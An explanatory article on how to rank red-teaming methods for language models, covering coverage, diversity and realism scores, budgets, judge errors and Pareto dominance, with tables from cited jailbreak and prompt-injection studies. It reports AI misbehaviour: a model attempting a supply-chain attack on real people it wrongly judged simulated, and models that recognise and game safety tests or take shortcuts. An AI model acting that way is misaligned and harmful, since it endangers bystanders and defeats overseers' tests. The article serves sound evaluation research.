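# How to rank red-teaming methods on coverage, diversity and realism

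## What does it mean to compare red-teaming methods, and why do their goals conflict?

Red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The tester may be a volunteer typing into a chat window, a specialist in biology or computer security, or another language model that writes thousands of test inputs. A red-teaming method is the procedure, human or automated, that produces the test inputs, and the target model is the system being tested.

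Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same fixed questions to every model, red teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as the main advantage of red-teaming, but adapting also makes the results hard to compare. According to the same report, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available can all change what a red team finds, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers 228 exercises and methods, with instructions that range from a single line to several hundred words and participants who range from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Two teams can test the same model and find quite different failures, so someone has to decide which way of testing was better.

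Researchers usually compare red-teaming methods by their attack success rate. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. An attack succeeds if a judge, typically another language model, decides that the response is unsafe. If a method submits 1,000 attacks and the judge marks 210 of the responses as unsafe, the rate is 21%.

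A success rate is easy to compute but also easy to misread. A method that finds one trick and repeats it a thousand times can have a success rate close to 100% while revealing only one flaw. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads), points out that a success rate averages over the techniques tested and so gives no information about any others. Of the three defences in its results, PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, but it removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. Ranking the defences by success rate alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for removing distinct vulnerabilities.

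### Who wants a ranking

Developers want to compare red-teaming methods because they increasingly use the output to train their models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teamer that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming challenge, it succeeded more often than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5 given the same task. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks. A developer that picks the wrong method for this kind of training trains its model against the wrong failures. The paper's main comparison was success rate, but it also lists diversity as a goal, because an attacker that collapses to a single style is less useful for training. Another goal is "validity", meaning that the attacker may alter only what a real adversary could reach.

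The EU AI Act gives auditors a legal reason to compare red-teaming methods. *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing. *Recital 114* adds that the testing may be done internally or by independent outsiders. To check whether a provider's tools reflect the state of the art, an auditor needs some view of which methods are better.

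Finally, researchers who publish new methods have to show that they improve on the old ones, of which there are many. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 37 published methods in one framework and ran them against 20 models.

### Three objectives and their formulas

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, proposes three measures to use alongside success rate. The measures are based on a written safety policy with 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy, defamation and elections. A method has to produce tests for every category, but it can choose which specific misbehaviour to target within each one.

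**Coverage** is the share of harm categories in which a method finds enough successful tests:

Coverage = (number of categories with a success rate above 10%) ÷ (number of categories)

The 10% threshold is a convention. The relevant experiments used 20,000 candidate tests per category. The target model answers each test five times, and the test counts as a success only if the judge marks all five answers as unsafe. Successful tests must also differ from one another in wording, so that a method cannot raise its score by changing a few words. The full formula averages over languages as well as categories, but the experiments used only English.

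**Diversity** is the mean number of distinct topics per category:

Diversity = (1/P) · Σ nₚ

Here P is the number of categories and nₚ is the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful tests from category p, or in all of them if the method found fewer. To count topics, Hu and colleagues convert each test into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar tests lie close together. An algorithm then groups nearby tests, and each group counts as one topic. A diversity of 196 therefore means that the tests sampled from a typical category covered about 196 topics.

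**Realism**, which Hu and colleagues call fidelity, is how closely the tests resemble what real users type. Its formula rests on perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Such a model reads a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity takes the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came, averages their logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

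PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log π(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) )

N is the number of predictions and π is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity is 50, as though the model were choosing among fifty equally likely continuations. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish.

Hu and colleagues took a small language model, GPT-2, and trained it further on a collection of real user prompts, so that "unsurprising" came to mean "like something a user would write". The realism score compares two perplexities under that model:

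Realism = (1/P) · Σ (PPL of real user prompts ÷ PPL of the method's tests in category p)

If real prompts have a perplexity of 30 and a method's tests have a perplexity of 60, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the tests are about as predictable as real prompts, and a lower ratio means they read less like real prompts.

This formula covers only wording, but realism involves more than that. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* illustrates the drawbacks of unrealistic testing.

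That 2026 study looked at teachers who built chatbots and tested them before students used them. The teachers tested with cooperative students in mind. Their tests covered 91% of the well-behaved ways in which users later approached the bots, but only 26% of the adversarial ones. When users got a bot to give them the answers, the bot's instructions already forbade it in 92% of cases.

### Eight variants, A to H

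Hu and colleagues report all three measures for eight variants of their own system, labelled A to H here. A and B are untuned, and C to H are tuned towards different mixes of the goals.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Success rate (%) | Diversity (topics) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.3 | 21.1 | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| B | 50.0 | 15.2 | 215.5 | 0.480 |
| C | 85.9 | 48.4 | 321.0 | 0.506 |
| D | 92.9 | 56.2 | 181.9 | 0.433 |
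| E | 92.9 | 54.9 | 216.1 | 0.441 |
| F | 85.9 | 52.5 | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| G | 85.9 | 53.5 | 173.6 | 0.520 |
| H | 85.9 | 50.9 | 169.2 | 0.553 |

Higher is better in every column. Coverage changes in steps of about seven percentage points, because there are only 14 categories. A covers nine of them, B seven, and D and E thirteen. The figure 85.9 doesn't match any whole number of categories and is probably a typo for 85.7, or twelve out of fourteen, but this doesn't affect any comparison. Because coverage is so coarse, Hu and colleagues also report the success rate averaged over the categories. This shows smaller changes that coverage misses, but it is closely tied to coverage and is not a separate fourth objective.

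All eight rows of the table are variants of one system, so they give little information about how that system compares with human red-teamers or rival software. The only target model is Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and, by late 2026, old. The table has no error bars, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap between 0.433 and 0.436 in realism would appear again in a second run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions whether success rates are comparable at all, and the same doubt applies to these scores. These limits are serious, so the table serves here only to illustrate how different ranking rules treat the same published numbers, not as evidence about which red-teaming method to choose.

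### The conflict in the numbers

No row wins every column. D and E have the best coverage, F the best diversity and H the best realism.

Moving from D to F nearly doubles diversity, from 181.9 topics to 346.4, but loses one harm category. Moving from D to H raises realism by more than a quarter, from 0.433 to 0.553, but lowers diversity from 181.9 topics to 169.2 and also loses one harm category. Each move improves one measure and worsens at least one other. F has more than twice as many topics as H, but its tests read much less like real prompts.

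Hu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the fixed computing budget. As target models become safer, successful tests become rarer, and the least compute-intensive way to collect enough of them in many categories is to rely on the few approaches that work best, which narrows the range of topics. Using phrasing that no ordinary user would think of also saves compute, but it makes the tests less realistic. An unlimited budget, which no tester has, might ease both problems.

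Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model against a small defending model in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. Diversity, measured as the average distance in meaning between the attacker's tests for the same harmful behaviour, had fallen by 37% to 39% by the end of training. Over the same period, the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first try succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. One family of approaches, absent from the untrained attacker's 20 successes, made up 63% of the successes late in training.

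In two of the three runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before it declined. The tests also grew longer during training, and length affects the distance measure. When Tava compared tests of similar length, the loss of diversity shrank to roughly 30%. The evaluation used 26 behaviours, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so its statistical margins probably understate the uncertainty. All three runs nevertheless ended with less diversity, because a learner rewarded only for success will do more of whatever succeeds.

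Realism also conflicts with success, and the best recent measurement uses much stronger models. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and the surrounding software, and monitors the target model's behaviour. Realism here means resemblance to real use rather than natural wording, because a target that recognises the test may behave better than it would in deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this by showing the target model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real deployment, and recording how often it picked the audit as more realistic.

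They then compared two ways of using a similar amount of computing. The first polished every move of the auditing model until it looked more like real use. The second ran the audit much longer, over several branches, and kept the branch with the worst behaviour. On all three models in the comparison (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5), the long audits drew out more worrying behaviour and were, on average, far less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch of the long audits reached a realism rate of only 18%, against 28% for the polished ones. But polishing also made the audits drift away from the behaviour they were meant to test. On GPT-5.5, the score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale of 0 to 1.

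The goals don't always conflict. In the table, C beats A in every column, so C dominates A. Deng and colleagues found something similar when they compared nine variants across six target models. Their baseline had a success rate of 0.153 and a diversity of 0.592, measured by how few words the tests share. One variant beat it on both, with 0.223 and 0.632. But the variant with the highest success rate (0.257) had a diversity of 0.580, below the baseline, and the most diverse variant (0.670) had a success rate of only 0.160.

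The comparison by Wang and colleagues is the strongest evidence that the goals need not always conflict, because it covers separate methods rather than versions of one. Against GPT-5.2, Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time with a diversity of only 0.174, which is consistent with a method that repeats one successful trick. But EvoSynth scored highest on both measures, with 99.0% success and a diversity of 0.820, so a sufficiently better method can improve on both goals at once. The comparison didn't measure coverage of harm categories or resemblance to real users, and EvoSynth may still do worse on those. The evidence suggests that a poor method can often be improved on several goals together, and that choosing becomes hard once only good methods remain.

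### When a trade-off is not clean

Suppose a team has to choose between D and F. Their realism scores are almost equal, but D covers one more harm category and F covers about 164 more topics per category. The table doesn't show which the team should prefer. To decide, the team needs an exchange rate, which is how much diversity it would give up to cover one more category. If it would give up more than 164 topics per category, it should choose D, and if less, F. When the rate is known and agreed, the team can rank the methods by arithmetic. The trade-off can fail to be this simple in three ways, which call for different remedies.

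**The rate may be unknown.** A developer may care about coverage and diversity only because they serve another goal, such as reducing serious failures after release. The rate then depends on how much each contributes to that goal, which the developer has not measured. It could help to train copies of a model on the output of D and of F, then count the failures that remain. *AutoPI* cites related work on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), in which models trained on a wider range of attack skills resisted unseen attacks better, with the amount of training data held fixed. Results like that could eventually be used to estimate the rate, at least for one developer and one kind of harm.

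**People may disagree about the rate at which to trade variety for coverage.** A regulator who fears a wholly untested category of harm may value coverage far more than variety, while an engineer who needs training data may value variety far more. Each has a definite rate, but experiments on the model may not bring them to agree, because they want different things from the test. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, reports motives that included observing attacks "in the wild", filling technical gaps, answering to an organisation's priorities and making models safer. The interviews did not ask anyone how many topics a gain in coverage was worth, so they show a likely source of disagreement but not its size. Such a disagreement calls for a fair way to combine several people's judgments, or a decision about whose judgment counts.

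**There may be no rate at all.** Even a single evaluator with all the facts, and nobody to argue with, might find that a missed category of harm and a narrower range of topics are different kinds of loss, with no number that converts one into the other. This is different from a tie. Suppose the evaluator cannot say that either D or F is better, and F then improves slightly, by five topics. If the two had been exactly equal in value, the improved F would be better than D. If the evaluator still cannot rank them, they were not equal, and any score that gives them the same value misdescribes the comparison. However, someone who is merely unsure of the rate will hesitate in the same way, so it can be hard for an observer to tell, even over a long time, whether the evaluator doesn't know the rate or no rate exists.

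Ranking rules differ in how they handle the lack of an exchange rate between criteria. Dominance places one method above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A weighted score puts the criteria on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, which sets an exchange rate even if there is no reason for choosing it. Majority rule places one method above another if it is ahead on more criteria. Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, ranks by the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. A partial ranking orders only the pairs for which there are good grounds.

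## Can scores for coverage, diversity and realism be compared between methods?

If two methods' scores measure different things, or measure the same thing with different errors, the ranking may have little to do with the methods themselves.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by researchers at Microsoft, gives two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. A success rate estimates the quantity a researcher cares about, such as the probability that a method gets a harmful answer to a request from a stated range of requests. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities for the two methods are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each success rate measures its own quantity accurately.

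Medical trials can fail either condition. If doctors compare survival two years after a new treatment with survival three years after the old one, the comparison is conceptually incoherent, and a larger trial would not fix it. If they compare three-year survival in both groups but miss more of the deaths in one group, the comparison is coherent but the measurement is invalid. The paper analyzes success rates, but comparisons of coverage, diversity and realism can fail in the same two ways.

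### One try against the best of many

A common failure of coherence is to give one method a single try per request and another method hundreds. The Microsoft researchers found an example in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 0.89 for a method called Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for another, GCG, against the model Llama 2 13B. GCG adds a computed string of characters to each harmful request, while Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's text-generation settings. Huang and colleagues took one response per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation they took 392 (eight at each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

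If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 0.98. A request that works once in a hundred tries will therefore almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and as a failure for GCG. According to the paper, a fairer comparison would have let GCG use 392 of the 500 strings it computes as it runs.

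The Microsoft researchers then reran Generation Exploitation on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request at every setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 at almost all settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. An example with five requests shows how both can happen. The one-try rate is 0.2 whether one request always succeeds and the other four never do, or each request succeeds a fifth of the time. But the best-of-49 rate is 0.2 in the first case and almost 1 in the second.

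Repeating a request unchanged is a strong method. The researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison by other researchers, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new method that gets many tries should at least beat repetition before anyone ranks it.

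### Equal budgets, but of what?

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tests 11 jailbreak methods on the same budget of calls to the target model. Its success rate at budget B is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the first B calls succeeds. Refused calls and calls a method uses to warm up both count towards the budget.

Three of the 11 methods have only five or eight fixed templates to try, so He and colleagues scored each of them at its own limit. The other eight can keep searching until the budget runs out. The table shows five of those eight, with their percentage success rates on a set of 100 harmful requests, averaged over five target models.

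| Calls to the target | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 50 | 98.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 47.8 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM, in which an attacking model rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario, ranks first of the eight methods at every call budget. The order of the others depends on the budget. PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply, ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with a hundred. TAP, which grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, ranks second up to ten calls. By 50 calls it has fallen behind Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the text and needs no attacking model. A test with five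 calls will therefore rank TAP and Best-of-N differently from a test with a hundred, though both rankings are correct for their budgets.

The fixed templates did surprisingly well. On a second set of 200 requests, CodeAttack's eight templates averaged 90.7%. Only one of the eight searching methods, ReNeLLM, did better, even though the others had 100 calls each.

Methods compared at the same number of target calls may still differ in total computation, because some need fewer target calls but make more calls to the attacking model. To reach 60% success on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and an average of 17.5 to its attacking model, while PAIR needed 13 and 7.1. The choice of attacking model can also change the ranking. When He and colleagues replaced one small attacking model with another of similar size, Rainbow Teaming's average at 100 calls fell from 77.2% to 66.4%,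 moving it from third place to fifth.

*AutoPI* sets the budget in computing instead of calls, because one attempt by a rival method, PIMiner, takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI. This choice changes which method ranks higher. With one attempt each, PIMiner breaks 31.9% of the test scenarios and AutoPI 10.4%. With equal computing, PIMiner gets 32 attempts and breaks 57.3%, while the AutoPI strategy with the highest success rate gets up to 601 attempts and breaks 68.2%.

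He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot observe how much computing power a closed model uses, and that methods using the same amount can make very different numbers of calls to the target. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of tester. A developer testing its own model is more likely to run short of computing power, while an outside auditor using a commercial interface is more likely to run into limits on calls.

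### When the judge makes mistakes

Equal budgets help with coherence, but the judge can still spoil the measurement. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If α is the true probability of success, the success rate that a researcher should expect to observe is:

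Expected success rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two target systems, both with a true success probability of 0.50. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected measured success rate is 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.46. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60. The second system appears much more vulnerable, although the two are equally vulnerable. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the problem.

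The same arithmetic can reverse the order of two methods tested on one system. Suppose method X truly succeeds 45% of the time and method Y 55%. The judge is lenient towards X's results, with the error rates of the second system, and stricter towards Y's, with the error rates of the first. The expected measured success rates are then 57% for X and 49% for Y, so the worse method appears to lead by eight percentage points.

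There is evidence that judges treat methods differently. The paper cites work showing that common judges wrongly count some confused, made-up answers as successes. Methods that add gibberish to a request may produce more of these answers, which would inflate their success rates. The paper also cites a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. One jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% when scored by a language model.

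If a researcher knows both error rates for each method, a correction is simple:

α = (observed success rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the paper's two systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, which are both 0.50. Finding the error rates is the hard part, because people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for every method. They also have to agree on what counts as a success, which many studies never define.

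Some test requests are also not harmful. The Microsoft researchers examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clear non-violations. Such a set would not be a valid measure of harm even if every judgment of whether the model complied were correct.

### Coverage depends on the list and the pass line

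Faulty requests like these can inflate coverage, because a method can appear to cover a category such as elections when the model has only answered harmless questions. Even with valid tests, coverage also depends on which categories are listed and what success rate a category needs to count as covered.

*AutoPI* reports coverage on three lists, from coarse to fine. The lists contain attack techniques rather than harms, and a technique counts as covered after one success, but the gap between methods still depends on how fine the list is. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI, PIMiner and a third method called CtH all cover all six broad classes, but on the list of 34 techniques, AutoPI covers 31, PIMiner 22 and CtH 21. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI covers five classes and CtH four, but both cover ten of the 132 sub-techniques. Each method had only four to six successes against Haiku, so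 a few more could change these results.

The pass line can affect coverage scores as much as the list of categories. Two methods might each run 20,000 tests in one category, with 1,980 successes for the first and 2,020 for the second. Their success rates would be 9.9% and 10.1%, a gap that chance could easily produce, but only the second method would cover the category under the 10% line used for variants A to H. With 14 categories, those 40 extra successes would raise its coverage by about seven percentage points, which equals D's lead over F.

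Changing the threshold, the success rate at which a category counts as covered, can also reverse a ranking. For example, one method might succeed on 12% of tests in all 14 categories, and another on 60% of tests in 12 categories and 9% in the other two. With a threshold of 10%, the first method has a coverage of 100% and the second 86%. With a threshold of 20%, the first has 0% and the second still has 86%. Publishing the success rate for every category would avoid this problem, because readers could choose their own threshold.

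### Three ways to measure diversity

Researchers measure the diversity of tests by how much their wording overlaps, by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or by how many attack types they cover from a fixed list, called a taxonomy.

Word overlap is easy to compute, but a paraphrase or translation can share almost no words with the original and still use the same trick. Embeddings should handle paraphrase better, but *AutoPI* cites evidence that surface edits can inflate both word-overlap and embedding distances. Length can also distort both measures. Tava found that part of an apparent loss of diversity disappeared among tests of similar length. A taxonomy avoids these problems, but someone has to write the list of tricks, and a trick that is not on it may go uncounted.

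The paper applies a taxonomy and two embedding measures to the same successful attacks. One embedding measure is the mean distance between pairs of attacks, where 0 means that all of them point in the same direction and 1 means that they are unrelated. The other is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different attacks in a sample:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

To compute the Vendi score, a researcher makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of attacks, divides it by the number of attacks and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the similarity is spread over independent directions. If a sample of 98 attacks consists of two unrelated tricks, each repeated 49 times, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are 0, so the Vendi score is 2. Mean distance cannot replace this count, because these two tricks alone give a mean distance of about 0.5, which is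 higher than that of any real method in the next table.

All figures in the table are for samples of 98 successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B. AutoPI appears three times, once for each of three strategies. The full sweep tries every sub-technique on the list and reworks the failures, the short sweep tries each only once, and the third strategy only rewrites one stock attack.

| Attack method | Techniques | Mean distance | Vendi score |
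|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, short sweep | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| CtH | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, one stock attack | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

The measures only partly agree. Technique counts and mean distance rank 11 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order and the other four in the opposite order. Rewriting one stock attack produces the fewest techniques but the third-highest Vendi score. AutoDojo ranks fourth on technique count and last on both embedding measures.

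Such disagreements arise partly because a single attack can combine several techniques. On a second, smaller benchmark, PIMiner's successful attacks each combined about five broad kinds of construction, compared with fewer than two for AutoPI. Samples of eight PIMiner attacks contained 16.9 techniques on average, while samples from AutoPI's full sweep contained 8.8. But the AutoPI attacks were slightly further apart in embedding distance (0.61 against 0.57). A developer who wants to see many techniques and one who wants attacks that differ from one another could therefore prefer different methods.

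#### Why the samples must be equal

Counts of topics or techniques tend to rise with the number of successes, because each success is another chance to show something new. CtH and AutoDojo both reach 21 techniques over all their successes, but CtH ties only because it has more successes. In samples of 98 successes, CtH shows 16.5 techniques and AutoDojo shows 18.9.

*AutoPI* equalises the samples by finding the smallest number of successes that any method has. It then draws samples of that size, usually 5,000 of them, from every method's successes and averages the results. Hu and colleagues partly equalised theirs by using samples of 1,000 successful tests per category, but a method has fewer than 1,000 successes in any category where under 5% of the 20,000 tests succeed. Variant A falls short in five categories and variant B in seven, so some of their topic counts may come from smaller samples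 and be too low.

#### Checking for circularity

AutoPI builds its attacks from a taxonomy that the paper's two authors wrote, and the paper measures coverage with the same taxonomy. A high count might show only that the system followed its own list. The paper takes three steps to guard against this. First, three separate runs of a language model label each attack from its text alone, with the method that produced it hidden, and a label counts if at least two runs agree. Second, the samples are equal in size. Third, the embedding measures don't use the taxonomy.

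The technique labels alone cannot show whether AutoPI's attacks are more varied, because AutoPI still searched the same list it is scored on. The other two checks are more informative, and they reduce its lead. Across all successful attacks, AutoPI uses 31 techniques and PIMiner 22, but at equal sample size the counts are 22.9 and 20.4. Embedding diversity is about equal with one embedding model and higher for PIMiner with another. On the harder scenarios, which a stock attack does not break, AutoPI scores higher with both models. Its attacks are therefore probably more varied on those scenarios, though by less than the 31-to-22 count suggests.

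A similar question applies to variants C to H, because Hu and colleagues tuned them towards the same goals they are scored on in the table. An independent measure of diversity would show whether F, with its 346 topics, is as varied as it appears.

### Two meanings of realism

Realism can mean that a test's wording resembles what users write, or that the target model does not suspect a test. The table of A to H measures wording, using the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the tests. Bland stock phrases can be more predictable than real prompts, so tests that use them can score higher than real prompts would. If real prompts have a perplexity of 30 and the tests have 20, the ratio is 1.5. All eight variants are well below 1, so the problem doesn't arise there. The score also doesn't measure whether the situation is plausible, so a fluent, natural request can score well even if its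 story is implausible.

For AI agents that work through long tasks, an implausible situation may matter more than odd wording, because it can give the test away. Testers can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If models come to reveal less in their written reasoning, such a count will miss more of their suspicion.

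The suspicion rate also depends on the target. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. A fixed set of tests could lose most of its realism score in that time. Suspicion rates are therefore comparable only between methods tested on the same version of the same model.

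A model can also suspect a simulation when the situation is real. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones will also make some realistic tests look fake, so a suspicion rate needs a baseline from real use. The paired comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues includes this baseline because the model sees an audit next to a real deployment. A rate of 50% would mean that the model cannot tell them apart.

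#### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changes the behaviour of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had looked for signs of awareness inside the model and asked a judge whether they were connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This does not show whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

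An experiment can answer that by changing only what the model is told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

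In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found instead that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions pushed performance in opposite directions. The two results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added mentions a benchmark but also hints that its purpose is to measure behaviour. They also come from different models and tasks, so neither establishes how models in general respond.

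Hsu and Arnesen also measure realism more directly, as the difference between how a model performs in an evaluation and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, so an unrealistic method may find failures that would be rarer in practice. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they suspect a test. This measure comes closest to what a red team needs to know, but it requires records of real use, which outside testers seldom have.

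### What a score sheet must state

Before anyone ranks the methods, the score sheet should state each method's budget in both target calls and compute, including any training before the test. Reporting success rates at several budgets is better still, because which method does better can depend on the budget, as it does with TAP and Best-of-N.

The sheet should also give the judge's true and false positive rates for each method. To estimate a false positive rate of about 20% to within five points, people would have to check roughly 250 failed attacks per method. Correcting for judge error also magnifies any uncertainty in the observed rate. With a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, the correction divides by the difference, 0.60, so a margin of error of three points becomes five, even before allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

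Every coverage or diversity score should be reported with its sample size and the list or embedding model used to compute it. Coverage scores should also include the pass threshold. Every realism score should be reported with its reference text or the name and version of the model that judged it.

Finally, each score needs a margin of uncertainty. To estimate theirs, He and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of harmful requests from their test set, each the size of the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculated every method's success rate on each sample. They then took the range that contained the middle 95% of results. These ranges overlapped for some methods, and He and colleagues warn against reading small gaps as a ranking. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Best-of-N scored 95% and Rainbow Teaming 94% on 100 requests, a difference of one request. They did not rerun the attacks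 or change the judge, so the ranges leave out error from those sources. A full margin would need repeated runs of each method.

The table of A to H meets some of these requirements. The eight variants share a target, a list of 14 categories and one set of formulas, so their scores are easier to compare than scores from separate papers. But the table gives no margins, and a rule that counts every difference will place F above D on realism because of a gap of 0.003.

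## When is one method better than another on every count?

A developer who replaces A with C gains on coverage, diversity and realism at once, so the choice needs no exchange rate. Dominance ranks pairs like this one and leaves every other pair alone. If a method X has scores x₁, …, xₖ on k criteria, with higher always better, then:

X dominates Y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every criterion i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one

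The Pareto front is the set of methods in the pool that no other method dominates.

Among the 28 pairs that can be formed from the eight methods, one method dominates the other on coverage, diversity and realism in only three. C dominates A and B by clear margins. E dominates D more narrowly. Both cover thirteen categories, but E has 34 more topics and scores 0.008 higher on realism. In the other 25 pairs, each method beats the other on at least one measure. No method dominates C, E, F, G or H, so these five make up the Pareto front.

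To check whether one method dominates another, we only need to know whether higher or lower is better on each criterion. We don't have to decide how many topics a harm category is worth, or put topics and perplexity ratios on a common scale. Replacing the topic counts with their logarithms, or with ranks from first to eighth, would give the same three ordered pairs. A dominated method also scores below the method that dominates it under any weighted score whose weights are all positive, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree to reject A.

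Teams should reject method A only if they are choosing a single method. Dominance compares totals, so some of A's 196 topics may not be among C's 321. A team that runs both may find failures with A that C misses.

### The list of criteria

The front depends heavily on which criteria are on the list.

| Criteria | Ordered pairs (of 28) | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, diversity | 17 | E, F |
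| Coverage, realism | 14 | E, H |
| Diversity, realism | 9 | C, F, G, H |
| Coverage, diversity, realism | 3 | C, E, F, G, H |
| All three and success rate | 2 | C, D, E, F, G, H |

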